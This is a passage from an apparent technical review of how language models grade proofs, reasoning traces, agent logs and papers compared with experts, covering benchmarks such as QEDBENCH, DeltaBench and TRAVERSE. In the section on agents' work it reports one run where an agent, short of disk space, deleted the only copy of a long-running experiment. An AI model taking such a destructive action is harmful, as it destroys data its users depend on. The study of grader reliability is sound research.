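The formulas assume that each run has a fresh chance of finding a flaw. But runs of the same model have the same training and often the same prompt, so a flaw that one run misses may escape the others too. Suppose every run misses the flaw in a share *s* of the flawed chains, and that on the rest each run independently misses it with probability *m*. Pessimistic aggregation then has a false acceptance rate of:

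*s* + (1 − *s*)*m*ⁿ

The false acceptance rate can't fall below *s*, however many runs the user adds. If *s* = 25% and *m* = 20%, a single run has a false acceptance rate of 40%, the same as in the earlier table. Five pessimistic runs accept 25% of flawed chains instead of 1%. Requiring three acceptances out of five passes 29%, and requiring eight out of twelve still passes 25%. No threshold removes the shared errors, because every run accepts those chains.

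Runs can also share false alarms. If every run flags the same correct step, the chain fails under either rule. But if all the false alarms fall on the same few sound chains, extra runs flag few new ones, so pessimistic aggregation wrongly rejects fewer chains than the formula predicts.

Measured results are closer to the second calculation than to the first. The scores that Huang and colleagues report for GPT-5-mini imply that a single reading accepts about 34% of flawed proofs. A version with up to seven checks per proof still accepted 18%, while seven independent readings would have accepted fewer than one in a thousand. Some of those checks covered only part of the proof, so the formula doesn't fit exactly, but the gap is too large for that to explain all of it.

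Varying the prompt makes the errors less alike. Naik and colleagues found that twelve calls with their best single prompt were less accurate and less repeatable than twelve calls with eight different prompts, even though they chose the best voting threshold for the single prompt after seeing the results. They attribute this to high correlation among the repeated votes. Mahdavi and colleagues likewise found that averaging repeated scores from the same set-up brought no consistent gain. Averaging scores from four different set-ups gave an average error of 1.11 points on the older olympiad problems, compared with 1.19 for the best single set-up.

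Another option is to use different models. Any two competent graders will agree on most items, so to find out whether their errors differ, the user has to compare their verdicts separately for flawed and sound chains. *FUSE* (2026), a method for combining graders without expert labels, reports separate correlations for correct and incorrect answers.

A grader may also share errors with the model that wrote the argument. In the study by Ma and colleagues, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 each disagreed most with the experts on its own proofs. Gemini overrated its own proofs by 1.42 points and DeepSeek-R1 by 0.99, but o3 underrated its own by 0.37. Favouring their own work can't be the only reason, because in *Hard2Verify* both GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the smallest share of errors in Gemini's solutions. Some models' errors seem harder for any grader to spot.

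### Checking the parts of a proof separately

The user can also have each run check a different part of the argument. Huang and colleagues' best method checks the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, and stops as soon as it finds an error. Finding an obvious error takes only one or two calls, and only proofs that pass the first checks get closer readings.

*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) divides a proof by its logic instead of its length. A model rewrites the proof as a set of modules, each containing its premises, its conclusion and the argument between them. The grader then checks one module at a time, taking the results that module cites as given, so each check involves only a short text even when the proof is long. A final model call determines which reported faults are serious enough to count.

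One olympiad solution proved that a set never contains both a number and its negative. A later lemma wrongly took this to mean that all the nonzero numbers in the set had the same sign. The set {1, −2} is a counterexample. The grader detected the mismatch when the earlier result was stated next to the lemma that used it.

Barkallah and colleagues tested the method on *Hard2Verify* with GPT-5.4 mini, a small 2026 model. They ran the model eight times and counted a step as wrong if any run flagged it. The modular grader and an ordinary one both found about 90% of the wrong steps, but the modular grader flagged 28% fewer correct steps per proof. GPT-5 found 79% of the wrong steps in 2025, but in a single run, so GPT-5.4 mini's higher figure doesn't show that it is the better grader.

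The rewriting can introduce new errors, or remove errors that were in the original, as the Lean translations did. The method can therefore include a step in which a model compares the new version with the original and corrects any differences. Without this step, the results were worse but still better than the ordinary grader's.

Repeated grading helped much less on research proofs. Barkallah and colleagues used GPT-5.5 to check 16 of the AI solutions that the First Proof referees had assessed, which contained 24 known errors. A single ordinary run found 54% of the errors, and further runs added almost nothing. A second run would have raised the share to 79% if the misses had been independent, so the ordinary grader evidently kept missing the same errors. The modular grader found 66% in one run and 71% with repeated runs, but with only 24 errors, the difference between the two methods is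 uncertain.

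## How model grades compare with experts' grades on proofs

Several research teams have compared models' grades with experts' grades on the same arguments. The average difference is often small, but the models still accept many flawed arguments. How many they accept depends on the subject, who wrote the argument and what counts as a pass.

### University-level proofs

The most detailed comparison is *QEDBENCH*, which has 272 problems from ten fields of university mathematics. Five solver models wrote a proof for each problem. Gonzalez and colleagues had 48 experts and seven model graders score the proofs between 0 and 1, counting 0.9 or more as a pass. In the main comparison, the experts and model graders all used the rubric that lets a proof omit what is trivial to a specialist.

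The experts passed 67.7% of the proofs. Three of the graders compare with them as follows:

| Grader | Proofs passed | False acceptance | False rejection | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro (OpenAI) | 74.1% | 38.0% | about 9% | 77% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (DeepSeek) | 72.2% | 39.6% | 12.3% | 74% |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 90.2% | 74.8% | about 2% | 61% |

The approximate rates and the balanced accuracies follow from the other figures and the experts' pass rate. GPT-5.2 Pro matched the experts most closely across the widest range of fields, but it still accepted more than a third of the flawed proofs. It may have had a small advantage because it drafted the rubrics, which the experts then revised.

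DeepSeek-V3's pass rate is the closest to the experts', but only because its errors partly cancel. Out of 1,000 proofs, the experts would pass 677 and fail 323. DeepSeek-V3 would fail 83 of the sound proofs and pass 128 of the flawed ones, for a total of 722 passes. That is only 45 more than the experts would pass, but 211 of its verdicts are wrong, and 18% of the proofs it passes are flawed.

The errors would not cancel on a set with a different share of sound proofs. If only 20% were sound, the same error rates would give a pass rate of 49%. Someone who knows both error rates can correct the pass rate, but the correction does not show which accepted proofs are flawed.

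GPT-5.2 Pro looks much better by its average error. Its scores differed from the experts' by 0.13 on average, and its mean score was 0.830 against their 0.795. The average error can be this small despite a false acceptance rate of 38% because many flawed proofs lie just below the pass mark. The experts gave 0.75 to a proof with one small, isolated mistake. Proofs in analysis often received this score for a subtle gap, such as confusing two kinds of convergence. A grader that gives such a proof 0.9 accepts a flawed proof with an error of only 0.15.

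### Errors that graders miss or excuse

One algebra problem shows how hard some of these flaws are to notice. The proofs used an isomorphism φ, a matching between two number systems that preserves sums and products. The argument works only if φ leaves every rational number *q* unchanged, and OpenAI's o3-deep-research justified this by writing φ(*q*) = *q*φ(1) = *q*. But preserving products only gives φ(*q*) = φ(*q*)φ(1). Writing *q* instead of φ(*q*) on the right assumes what the line is supposed to prove. An expert pointed out the circularity and gave the proof 0.5.

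The claim is true and has a short proof. Since φ(1) = 1, we have φ(2) = φ(1) + φ(1) = 2, and the same reasoning extends to all whole numbers and then to fractions. A grader that knows this proof can easily fill in the correct argument and miss that the written one is circular.

Three other solvers used the same fact without justifying it. The experts gave each proof 0.75, a failing grade, partly because of this omission. Another specialist might have considered the fact too familiar to need a proof, and the rubric allowed such omissions. A grader that passed these proofs would count as accepting flawed ones, so part of the 38.0% may reflect disagreement about what needs proof.

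Other acceptances are harder to excuse, such as those on an algebra problem that asked for a proof of a false statement. Some solvers claimed to prove it using invented facts, for example that the polynomials in two variables, *x* and *y*, form a principal ideal domain. If they did, every polynomial with no constant term would be a multiple of one such polynomial, which would then divide both *x* and *y*, but only constants divide both. The experts gave 0 or 0.25 to the proofs whose marks Gonzalez and colleagues quote, while nearly every model grader gave 0.9 to proofs of this kind.

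Graders also took marks off solvers who noticed that a statement was false. One solver gave a counterexample to a false equivalence in a problem about minimum spanning trees, the sets of links that connect a network with the lowest total weight. DeepSeek-V3 marked the counterexample as valid but gave the solution only 0.75 because it did not prove the equivalence. The same comment endorsed a replacement claim that an expert had called wrong in another comment on the problem.

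When a solver returned only the problem and an error message, the experts gave 0, but GPT-5.2 Pro repeatedly gave 0.25 or 0.5. This partial credit raises a grader's average score without affecting its false acceptance rate, because it is below the pass mark.

Experts could be generous too. One research-level problem asked for a Venn diagram made of identical convex polygons, which is known to be impossible for larger numbers of sets. An expert wrote that Claude Sonnet 4.5's solution was wrong but still gave it 0.75. Two other solvers received credit partly because the problem was hard. The experts' pass-or-fail verdicts on these proofs are reasonable, but their exact scores are a less reliable standard.

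GPT-5.2 Pro sometimes gave a proof half marks and then described a fatal flaw in it. Graders in the main experiment had to return a score before explaining it, so GPT-5.2 Pro may have found the flaw only while writing the explanation. Some models might also have scored more accurately if they had written their analysis first. But in additional runs where graders could write an analysis before or after scoring, they still often gave generous scores to proofs in which they had found serious flaws.

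### Fields and rubrics

Model grades exceeded experts' grades most in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arranging. On average, Llama 4 Maverick scored these proofs 0.36 higher than the experts did, and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 Max scored them 0.30 higher. In complex analysis, DeepSeek-V3 scored proofs 0.14 lower than the experts did, and xAI's Grok 4 scored them 0.15 lower. Gonzalez and colleagues suggest that experts accept proofs that leave out steps in standard integrals, while models require those steps to be written. In combinatorics, they think models give credit to arguments that only look rigorous.

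Differences in how well the solvers did may be a simpler explanation for part of this pattern. They did very well in complex analysis and poorly in combinatorics, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 proved only 27.3% of the results. A grader's mistakes can lower scores but hardly raise them when nearly every proof deserves a score close to 1. Mistakes are more likely to raise scores when many proofs deserve a low one. A grader that was equally error-prone in both fields would seem harsh in complex analysis and lenient in combinatorics. The samples are also small. The published pass rates for combinatorics are all multiples of one eleventh, which suggests only 11 problems and 55 proofs.

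Gonzalez and colleagues also had the graders use the stricter, course-specific rubric, which penalises advanced theorems that a proof does not derive. These are the results for all seven graders:

| Grader | Agreement with experts | False acceptance | False rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 81.7% | 41.1% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 81.6% | 34.4% | 11.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 81.5% | 41.5% | 7.9% |
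| Grok 4 | 80.6% | 39.4% | 10.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.9% | 35.1% | 16.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 Max | 76.9% | 59.5% | 6.3% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 74.9% | 72.1% | 3.4% |

The best and worst graders' agreement with the experts differs by less than seven points, but the worst grader accepts more than twice as many flawed proofs as GPT-5.2 Pro. A stricter rubric lowered GPT-5.2 Pro's false acceptance rate by only 3.6 points and Llama's by 2.7. GPT-5.2 Pro's correlation with the experts fell from 0.69 to 0.67. Gonzalez and colleagues conclude that graders largely apply their own standards for a good proof instead of the rubric's.

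The fall in correlation is weak evidence for that conclusion, because the experts had not used the stricter rubric. A grader that followed it perfectly would fail some proofs that the experts had passed, and these would appear in the table as false rejections. The scores themselves are better evidence, because they hardly changed. The average for Gemini 3 Pro's proofs, for example, fell from 0.957 to 0.926. Experts would have to mark the same proofs under the stricter rubric to establish how far it should have fallen. Instructions can matter elsewhere, as Naik, Shabadi and colleagues showed when they tested the strict prompt.

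### Students' exam answers

The proofs in *QEDBENCH* all come from models. *RealMath-Eval* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested graders on 224 exam answers by high-school students, 16 for each of 14 problems in topics such as trigonometry and sequences. Each grader received a reference solution with a step-by-step marking scheme and had to analyse the answer before scoring it. For comparison, the team had smaller language models write another 224 answers in the role of students, and experts marked those as well.

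| Grader | Exact match, students | Exact match, models | Off by 2 or more, students | Off by 2 or more, models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 37.9% | 57.8% | 26.3% | 17.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37.7% | 67.6% | 28.7% | 12.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.9% | 51.6% | 41.1% | 26.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25.9% | 37.4% | 48.7% | 43.4% |

A second person marked 50 of the students' answers without seeing the first marks. The two people gave the same score to 82% and never differed by two or more points. With a sample of 50, the true rate of such differences could be as high as about 6%, but that is far below the best grader's 26.3%.

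The published examples have a maximum of 14 points, so a two-point error can be modest. The squared errors of Qwen 3.5 Plus imply a typical error of about 1.6 points, but the model was off by five or more points on 1.8% of the students' answers. GPT-5.2 was off by that much on 7.6%.

Graders did better on model-written answers in every case, although the difference was small for DeepSeek-V3.2. Mao and colleagues suggest that students make mistakes that language models do not predict. To test this, they had a small model predict how each piece of faulty reasoning would continue. Their measure of how well it predicted the next step averaged 0.11 for students' errors and 0.33 for models' errors.

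This comparison supports their explanation but doesn't establish it, because it looks only at each group of answers as a whole. The evidence would be stronger if graders made more mistakes on the less predictable answers within the students' group. The students' answers had also gone through handwriting recognition and translation into English, which the models' answers did not need. The team corrected the text and removed answers with serious recognition errors, but small distortions could still account for some of the difference.

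The team also studied the 64 student answers where Gemini 3 Pro was off by two or more points. In 26 of them, the disagreement was over how heavily to penalise a mistake. In another 20, Gemini was too lenient about logical gaps, and the other 18 involved skipped steps or unusual presentation. None came from Gemini failing to recognise a valid alternative method.

In one of these cases, a student simplifying a trigonometric function replaced 2 sin *x* cos *x* with 2 sin 2*x* instead of sin 2*x*. Gemini identified this as a major error but gave credit for most of the later work as "error carried forward". It awarded 11 of the 14 points, while the expert awarded 2. The wrong function happened to have the same minimum as the correct one on the relevant interval, so part of the later work reached a correct value.

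In another example, a student had to show that a sequence is geometric, meaning that each term is the same multiple of the one before. The student checked only the first few terms and later left a term out of a sum. Gemini noted both faults but took off one point for the missing proof and three for the sum. It gave the student 10 points, while the expert gave 5.

In these cases, Gemini found the faults but misjudged how many marks to deduct for them. Teachers may share a convention on follow-through credit that the marking scheme does not state. That does not seem to be the whole explanation, because a few marked examples should then have helped. When Mao and colleagues gave the graders two marked answers to the same problem, Qwen 3.5 Plus and Gemini 3 Pro still matched the experts' scores less than 40% of the time. Changing the prompt or taking a vote also made little difference.

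### Four categories or pass and fail

Exact agreement is hard to reach when the scale has many values. IMO-GradingBench, a test set from *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*, reduces this problem by using four categories. It contains 1,000 solutions to hard olympiad problems, with human marks from 0 to 7 converted to "correct" (7 points), "almost" (6), "partial" (1) and "incorrect" (0). The categories are about equally common, so a grader that guesses is right 25% of the time.

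A grader can do poorly at choosing the category and still be good at separating the upper two from the lower two. Suppose it judges 100 solutions of each kind, with these invented results:

| Expert's category | Grader: correct | Grader: almost | Grader: partial | Grader: incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 65 | 25 | 8 | 2 |
| Almost | 40 | 42 | 14 | 4 |
| Partial | 5 | 10 | 45 | 40 |
| Incorrect | 2 | 5 | 38 | 55 |

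The grader chooses the right category for 207 of the 400 solutions (52%). If "correct" and "almost" both count as a pass, it correctly decides pass or fail for 350 (87.5%). This figure is higher because most of the grader's mistakes are between neighbouring categories on the same side of the pass mark.

If only "correct" counts as a pass, the figure drops to 79.5%, only 4.5 points above what a grader would score by rejecting everything. The grader also accepts 40 of the 100 "almost" solutions. These are the difficult cases for someone who needs strictly sound proofs, and the 87.5% figure leaves them out. A published pass-or-fail accuracy therefore means little unless the reader knows where the pass mark is and how many solutions are close to it.

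Experts do not always give a proof the same score. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs*, two experts gave identical scores out of 7 to 58% of the 48 solutions and scores within one point of each other to 85%. Their agreement measured by quadratic weighted kappa, which penalises a disagreement by the square of its size, was 0.76, higher than that of any of the 20 models tested. The team inserted the errors in these solutions into correct proofs, and graders might do better or worse on natural errors.

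Grading errors on individual proofs can also cancel out in a model's average score, as they did in DeepSeek-V3's pass rate. The Google DeepMind team behind IMO-GradingBench built a proof grader from Gemini 2.5 Pro and found that its scores correlated well with the experts' when comparing models. The team considered the grader a reasonable substitute for experts in ranking models but used human marks for its main results.

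The same Gemini model was nearly as good as a person at checking final answers. It accepted only 1 of 275 wrong answers (0.4%) and rejected 8 of 525 right ones. This low false acceptance rate on answers is therefore weak evidence of how the model would do on proofs.

### What the better graders achieve

Models compare most favourably with experts on the pass-or-fail verdicts that Dekoninck and colleagues collected in the Open Proof Corpus. According to *The Mathematician's Assistant* (2025), a paper on using AI in mathematical research, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the right verdict 85.4% of the time, compared with a human baseline of 90.4%.

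The difference between Gemini and the judges may be larger than five points. The 90.4% seems to be how often two judges agreed, and when they disagree, only one of them has to be wrong. If judges err independently, each would be wrong about 5% of the time. Their errors would also have lowered Gemini's measured accuracy. Correcting for this, Gemini would be wrong about 11% of the time, roughly twice as often as a judge. This is still a good result for a 2025 model, although we can't tell from a single accuracy figure how many of the errors were false acceptances.

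The newer GPT-5 graded the corpus better than Gemini 2.5 Pro. Dekoninck and colleagues also trained a model with only 8 billion parameters on the human verdicts, and it matched Gemini 2.5 Pro and came close to GPT-5. This shows that a small model can learn to grade well from enough expert labels. But the model was trained and tested on the same collection, so it may have learned these judges' particular standards and could be less accurate on other kinds of proof.

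Newer models often grade better, but not always. Llama 4 Maverick, from early 2025, was the most lenient grader in *QEDBENCH*, and GPT-5.2 Pro, from the end of that year, was the most reliable. But on students' exam answers, GPT-5.2 made many more large errors than Gemini 3 Pro. In experiments by Naik and colleagues, GPT-5.2 at high effort accepted only 5% of flawed competition proofs, while the Pro version accepted 38.0% of the flawed proofs in *QEDBENCH*. The tests used different proofs, instructions and pass marks, so neither figure is a general error rate.

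### Polished writing and familiar authors

A proof's appearance may also affect its grade. Gonzalez and colleagues measured how densely each proof used LaTeX, the code in which mathematicians write formulas. Qwen 2.5 Max and Llama 4 Maverick tended to give higher scores to proofs with denser LaTeX (correlations of 0.17 and 0.16), but GPT-5.2 Pro did not (−0.04).

These correlations are weak, with density accounting for less than 3% of the variation in either model's scores. If they arose because better proofs contained more formulas, the scores of GPT-5.2 Pro, which were closer to the experts', should have correlated with density too. The results are therefore some evidence that the two lenient graders give proofs credit for looking mathematical, though the effect is much too small to explain why Llama passed three-quarters of the flawed proofs.

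An experiment by Mao and colleagues also suggests that style plays a limited role. They took 72 student answers that a grader had scored wrongly by at least two points and had a model rewrite them in a standard format without changing the reasoning. For 64 of the rewritten answers, the score was still wrong by at least two points. The improvement in the other eight may not be due to the rewriting, because the team had chosen answers with large errors, and grading the original text again might also have reduced some of those errors.

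A grader might also favour proofs by its own model family. Gonzalez and colleagues estimated how much a shared family changed a proof's score, after adjusting for the experts' score and each grader's strictness. On a scale from 0 to 1, Gemini gave its own family's proofs 0.033 more than expected, while the GPT, Claude and DeepSeek graders gave theirs at most 0.014 less. Gemini's bonus is too small to matter much for a single proof, but it is about as large as GPT-5.2 Pro's average overscoring of all proofs, so it could change the order of two models with similar averages.

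*The Mathematician's Assistant*, by contrast, reports that models were significantly worse at finding errors in their own proofs on the Open Proof Corpus. This is consistent with the small family effect in *QEDBENCH*, where the grader and solver were often different models from the same family, such as Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. A model that uses a false lemma in a proof will probably also miss the error when it grades that proof.

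That would be a shared mistake rather than favouritism. A grader that favours its own proofs should accept more of the flawed ones and reject fewer of the sound ones, whereas a shared false belief mainly makes it accept more of the flawed ones. Overall accuracy can't distinguish between the two, so a test for self-preference needs separate rates of false acceptance and false rejection for each pair of grader and author.

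## Long reasoning traces and research papers

The olympiad solutions in *Hard2Verify* have about nine steps each, but a model working on a hard problem can write thousands of words before it answers. This *reasoning trace* contains abandoned attempts, revisions and repeated checks as well as the argument for the conclusion. Research papers can be even longer. Graders of these texts often have to look many pages back or ahead to decide whether an error matters.

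*Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) inserted errors such as 3 + 4 = 6 into the middle of models' traces and let the models continue. The models often recovered and gave the correct answer. A grader that stops at the first false line would wrongly reject such a trace, but a grader that assumes the model will correct its errors would also pass traces where the model doesn't.

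The critic in *ExComm* (2026) has to report where the first error is and whether later steps recover from it. Recovery is harder to judge, so the critic receives a reference solution, which shows where the reasoning returns to a correct path. Open research problems have no reference solution, so a critic grading work on them would lack this help.

### Marking traces by section

*Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) was an early attempt to measure how well models grade long traces. Its test set, DeltaBench, appeared in February 2025 and contains 1,236 traces by early reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1, on problems in mathematics, programming, science and general reasoning. The traces average 4,418 tokens, or roughly 3,000 words, and the longest has 13,246 tokens.

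GPT-4 grouped the steps in these traces into sections, each covering a separate subtask such as analysing the problem or verifying a result. Splitting the traces at every blank line would have given annotators a huge number of steps, many of them trivial. The average trace has 16 sections. Annotators with advanced degrees marked whether each section was useful and whether it contained an error. If it did, they recorded the first wrong step and a correction. This cost about 15 dollars a trace, or roughly 18,500 dollars for the whole set.

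Marking sections instead of individual steps saves work but loses detail. A section can contain dozens of steps, and a grader gets credit for flagging a faulty section even if the step it objects to is correct.

The annotators judged 27% of the sections redundant. They also found that about 68% of the models' reflections, the passages where a model reconsiders its work, did not help it reach the right answer. A remark such as "wait, let me check that" is therefore weak evidence that the model has corrected a mistake.

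He and colleagues scored graders by *precision*, the share of flagged sections that really contain an error, and *recall*, the share of faulty sections that the grader flags. Recall is 100% minus the false acceptance rate for sections. The F1 score combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose 4 of a trace's 16 sections are faulty, and a grader flags 5 sections, 2 of them faulty. Its precision is 40%, its recall is 50% and its F1 is 44%. Unlike the balanced F1 in *Hard2Verify*, this F1 gives no credit for leaving correct sections unflagged. A grader that flagged all 16 sections would have a precision of 25%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 40%, so a middling F1 may reflect very little skill.

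These are the results for five of the graders:

| Grader | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 37.4% | 57.2% | 40.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 35.4% | 49.9% | 37.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 35.0% | 30.3% | 29.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 32.7% | 29.2% | 28.4% |
| o1-preview | 30.6% | 27.9% | 27.0% |

GPT-4-turbo did best, but it missed 43% of the faulty sections, and more than 60% of its flags were false alarms. The F1 scores are lower than those calculated directly from the other two columns because the team calculated F1 for each trace and then averaged the results.

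The ranking depends partly on the threshold for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, the one process reward model in the table. With a different threshold, its F1 rose from 29.2% to 46.5%, higher than GPT-4-turbo's. He et al. think the higher score overestimates the model, because that threshold forces it to flag a fixed proportion of sections.

The two reasoning models in the table, DeepSeek-R1 and o1-preview, did worse than the small GPT-4o-mini. They sometimes failed to follow the grading instructions, and o1-preview tended to assume that traces were correct. That ranking is now mostly outdated, since newer models on *Hard2Verify* graded better when they reasoned for longer. The team chose traces that automatic checks had marked as probably wrong, so the results are a poor measure of how often graders reject sound traces.

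The critics' F1 scores were highest for traces of 1,000 to 3,000 tokens and markedly lower for traces of 4,000 to 7,000. The process reward models, which score one section at a time instead of judging the whole trace at once, were much steadier across lengths. This suggests that input length is part of the problem, even if longer traces may also come from harder problems. However, the process reward models scored lower overall and so had less room to fall.

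### Records of agents' work

An *agent* is a language model that carries out a task by taking actions, such as running commands or searching the web, and reading the results. Its log resembles a reasoning trace, except that each step contains a thought, an action and its result.

In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) had people mark the first mistake in agents' runs on software engineering, computer use and bioinformatics tasks. A step counted as a mistake only if it was wrong given the evidence the agent had at the time. Two annotators independently reviewed each run, with a kappa of 0.77 on whether it contained a mistake and 0.73 on which step was the first mistake. The resulting benchmark, TRAVERSE, has 1,423 runs with an average of 31 steps.

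Six model graders, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, then looked for the first mistake. The best of them found it in 26.8% of software runs and 32.3% of computer-use runs, compared with about 3% for picking one of 31 steps at random. Accuracy fell as runs got longer. The graders were better at telling whether a run had failed at all, but every grader either flagged too many correct runs or missed too many failures.

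The first mistake is hard to find because so many others follow from it. A step was 11 to 14 times as likely to be wrong after a wrong step as after a correct one. Invalid actions were the most common mistakes, but most resulted from an earlier error in reasoning or planning, so a grader that flags an invalid action has usually found a real mistake but not the first one.

Checking only whether the agent completed the task has the same weakness as final-answer checking. In one run that the benchmark scored as solved, an agent ran out of disk space and cleared the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment.

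Rahman and colleagues trained Scout, a verifier with 4 billion parameters, to find first mistakes using their labels for software and computer-use runs. Scout found more first mistakes than the six large models and also worked on the bioinformatics runs, a field it had not trained on. When the team used it to choose the best of an agent's candidate runs, the success rate rose from 81.8% to 90.2% on one set of computer tasks and from 75.6% to 78.0% on one set of software tasks. Some of Scout's advantage in finding mistakes may come from learning these annotators' conventions, but that would not explain the higher success rates.

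*AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026), another collection of agent runs, gives a neutral label to reasonable exploration, such as trying a valid web address that returns an error. After a mistake, every step that depends on it counts as wrong until the agent corrects the mistake or moves on to an independent subtask. This is the strict convention with an allowance for recovery, which suits texts where self-correction is common. The 20 models tested leaned towards positive labels and had trouble telling neutral steps from wrong ones.

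The annotators for *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) look for the earliest step that directly causes a failure, in software runs that average 120 steps. Suppose an agent acts on a wrong date at step 5, undoes the damage at step 8 and deletes a file it needs at step 20. Someone marking the first mistake would probably choose step 5, while someone marking the cause of the failure would choose step 20. *CatchBench* (2026) also notes that a run may contain poor steps besides the decisive one. A grader's score on one kind of label is therefore a poor guide to its score on the other.

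### Errors in research papers

Most papers contain some mistake, so a grader also has to decide which mistakes matter. In *To Err Is Human* (2025), a model checked 60 published papers on AI and raised 316 objections. Human researchers confirmed 263 of them (83.2%), an average of more than four mistakes per paper, but considered only 86 of those substantive. To measure recall, the team inserted 90 mistakes into papers, and the model found 60% of them.

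Asking a language model whether a paper contains errors reveals little. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026), three models read the full text of articles from eight journals. Gemma 3 27B reported "clear errors" in almost every article, and GPT-OSS 120B reported them in over 90% of articles from six of the journals. Many of those verdicts may be true, but an editor could not use them to decide which articles to investigate.

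*FLAWS* (2025) used language models to insert errors into peer-reviewed papers, producing 713 test cases in which the errors invalidate key claims. Five model graders then tried to find the faulty passage. GPT-5 did best, but even when allowed to name ten passages, it included the right one only 39.1% of the time. Inserted errors may be easier or harder to find than the ones authors make themselves, so neither this figure nor the 60% is a reliable estimate for natural errors.

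### Rewriting a proof as modules

In a long proof, a step may rely on a result from many pages earlier. Barkallah and colleagues rewrite the proof as modules with stated premises and conclusions, which places each step next to the results it uses. They call this method *Pseudo-Formalization* because it borrows the structure of a formal proof but keeps ordinary mathematical language. It can't guarantee correctness as Lean can, but it also works in areas of mathematics that nobody has yet formalised.

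After the rewriting, a model compares the modules with the original text and sends back any that differ in meaning. When the model checks a module, it receives the premises that apply to that module and the statements of the results cited there, but not their proofs. Finally, the model compares the reported errors with the original proof and discards any that the rewriting introduced.

The *dependency graph* has an arrow from each module to every module whose conclusion it uses. It must not contain loops, because otherwise modules A and B could rely on each other and both pass without either being established. A second structure records which assumptions a module inherits. If a section begins "let S be a vector space", every module in that section can use S without defining it again. Each module has at most one parent, so it cannot inherit conflicting definitions of S.

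In principle, checking the modules one by one is enough to show that the proof is sound, provided every check is right. A module that cites no others can be checked using only its own premises. Once it passes, the modules that cite it can rely on its conclusion, and so on up to the theorem.

In the olympiad solution that misused the sign result, for example, the grader only had to check whether the nonzero elements of a set that never contains both *d* and −*d* must all have the same sign. It did not have to reread the rest of the solution.

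The grader assumes that cited results are true, so it passes a module that correctly uses a false lemma. This resembles the examiners' practice of "error carried forward". To match the strict labels in *Hard2Verify*, the final call has to identify which later steps depend on the error.

### What the theorem on context length assumes

Barkallah and colleagues also prove that the text needed for each check does not have to grow with the proof. Suppose a proof has *n* modules and that each module's premises, conclusion and argument have a length of at most *L* characters. Suppose also that a module inherits premises from at most *D* others. It takes at least one character to cite a result, so an argument of *L* characters can cite at most *L* results. The input for one check then has a length of at most a constant times

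L(L + D + 1)

This expression does not contain *n*. Checking a longer proof takes more calls, but each call can stay the same size. A grader that reads the whole proof at once needs an input that grows with *n*.

The bound is very loose, since a real argument of 1,000 characters does not cite 1,000 results. Suppose a module cites three results and inherits premises from three others, and all seven are 1,000 characters long. The check then covers 7,000 characters, whether the proof has 20 modules (20,000 characters) or 200 (200,000 characters).

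The theorem assumes that a proof of this kind already exists, that *L* and *D* stay fixed as *n* grows, and that the time a check takes is proportional to the length of its input. It shows that a language model of fixed size can carry out the checks under these assumptions, but not that the model's verdicts will be correct. Shorter inputs may lead to better verdicts, because models in experiments did worse as their input grew, but even a short module can contain an argument too subtle for the model.

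In the *Hard2Verify* experiments, the input for each module check did not grow with the length of the solution. But those solutions are short compared with a research paper, and the instructions limited the rewrite to three levels (theorem, propositions and lemmas).

### Checking steps with and without their context

The gain could come from splitting the work into many small calls rather than from the rewriting. To test this, Barkallah and colleagues removed parts of the method and ran the variants on the 200 *Hard2Verify* solutions with GPT-5.4 mini. The baseline was direct grading, in which one call reads the whole solution.

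| Variant | Result |
|---|---|
| Full method | Better than direct grading |
| Without comparing the rewrite to the original | Slightly worse than the full method, better than direct grading |
| One call to grade the whole rewritten proof | Worse than the full method, better than direct grading |
| Module checks taken at face value, without the final review | Worse than direct grading |
| One call per original step, with the full solution visible | More precise, but needs six runs to find as many wrong steps as one direct call |
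| One call per original step, with only the problem visible | Worse precision and recall than with the full solution visible |

The gain did not come from splitting the work into separate calls. Checking each original step in its own call took about as many calls as checking the modules but found far fewer wrong steps. Hiding the rest of the solution made the results even worse.

In the tank argument, a grader that sees only "the empty part is 1 − 1/4 = 3/4" can confirm the subtraction but can't tell whether the full part is 1/4. A grader with the whole solution can look this up, but it has to find the relevant line. If the solution is split into modules, the module containing this step cites the 1/4 as a result, and a separate check of the module meant to prove that result should find the invalid cancellation.

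The final review is needed partly because the module checks raise objections that don't apply to the original. It also has to mark steps that inherit an error, which the module checks are designed to ignore. Without the final review, some of the method's apparent misses may have been steps that were wrong only under the strict convention, which counts inherited errors.

The comparison with the original does not guarantee a faithful rewrite. For competition solutions, the model gets up to three attempts. If the third also fails this comparison, the procedure still uses it if its format is readable. A rewrite that repairs a faulty step can then hide the error from the module check, and only the final review could still catch it.

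### Results on research mathematics

To test a grader on full papers, Barkallah and colleagues collected mathematical papers whose authors had posted a corrected version and named the faulty lemma or theorem in a comment. The grader read the uncorrected version. The collection has 100 papers with 109 known errors, although an appendix describes a final set of only 35. The cost figures count 100 papers, which supports the larger number.

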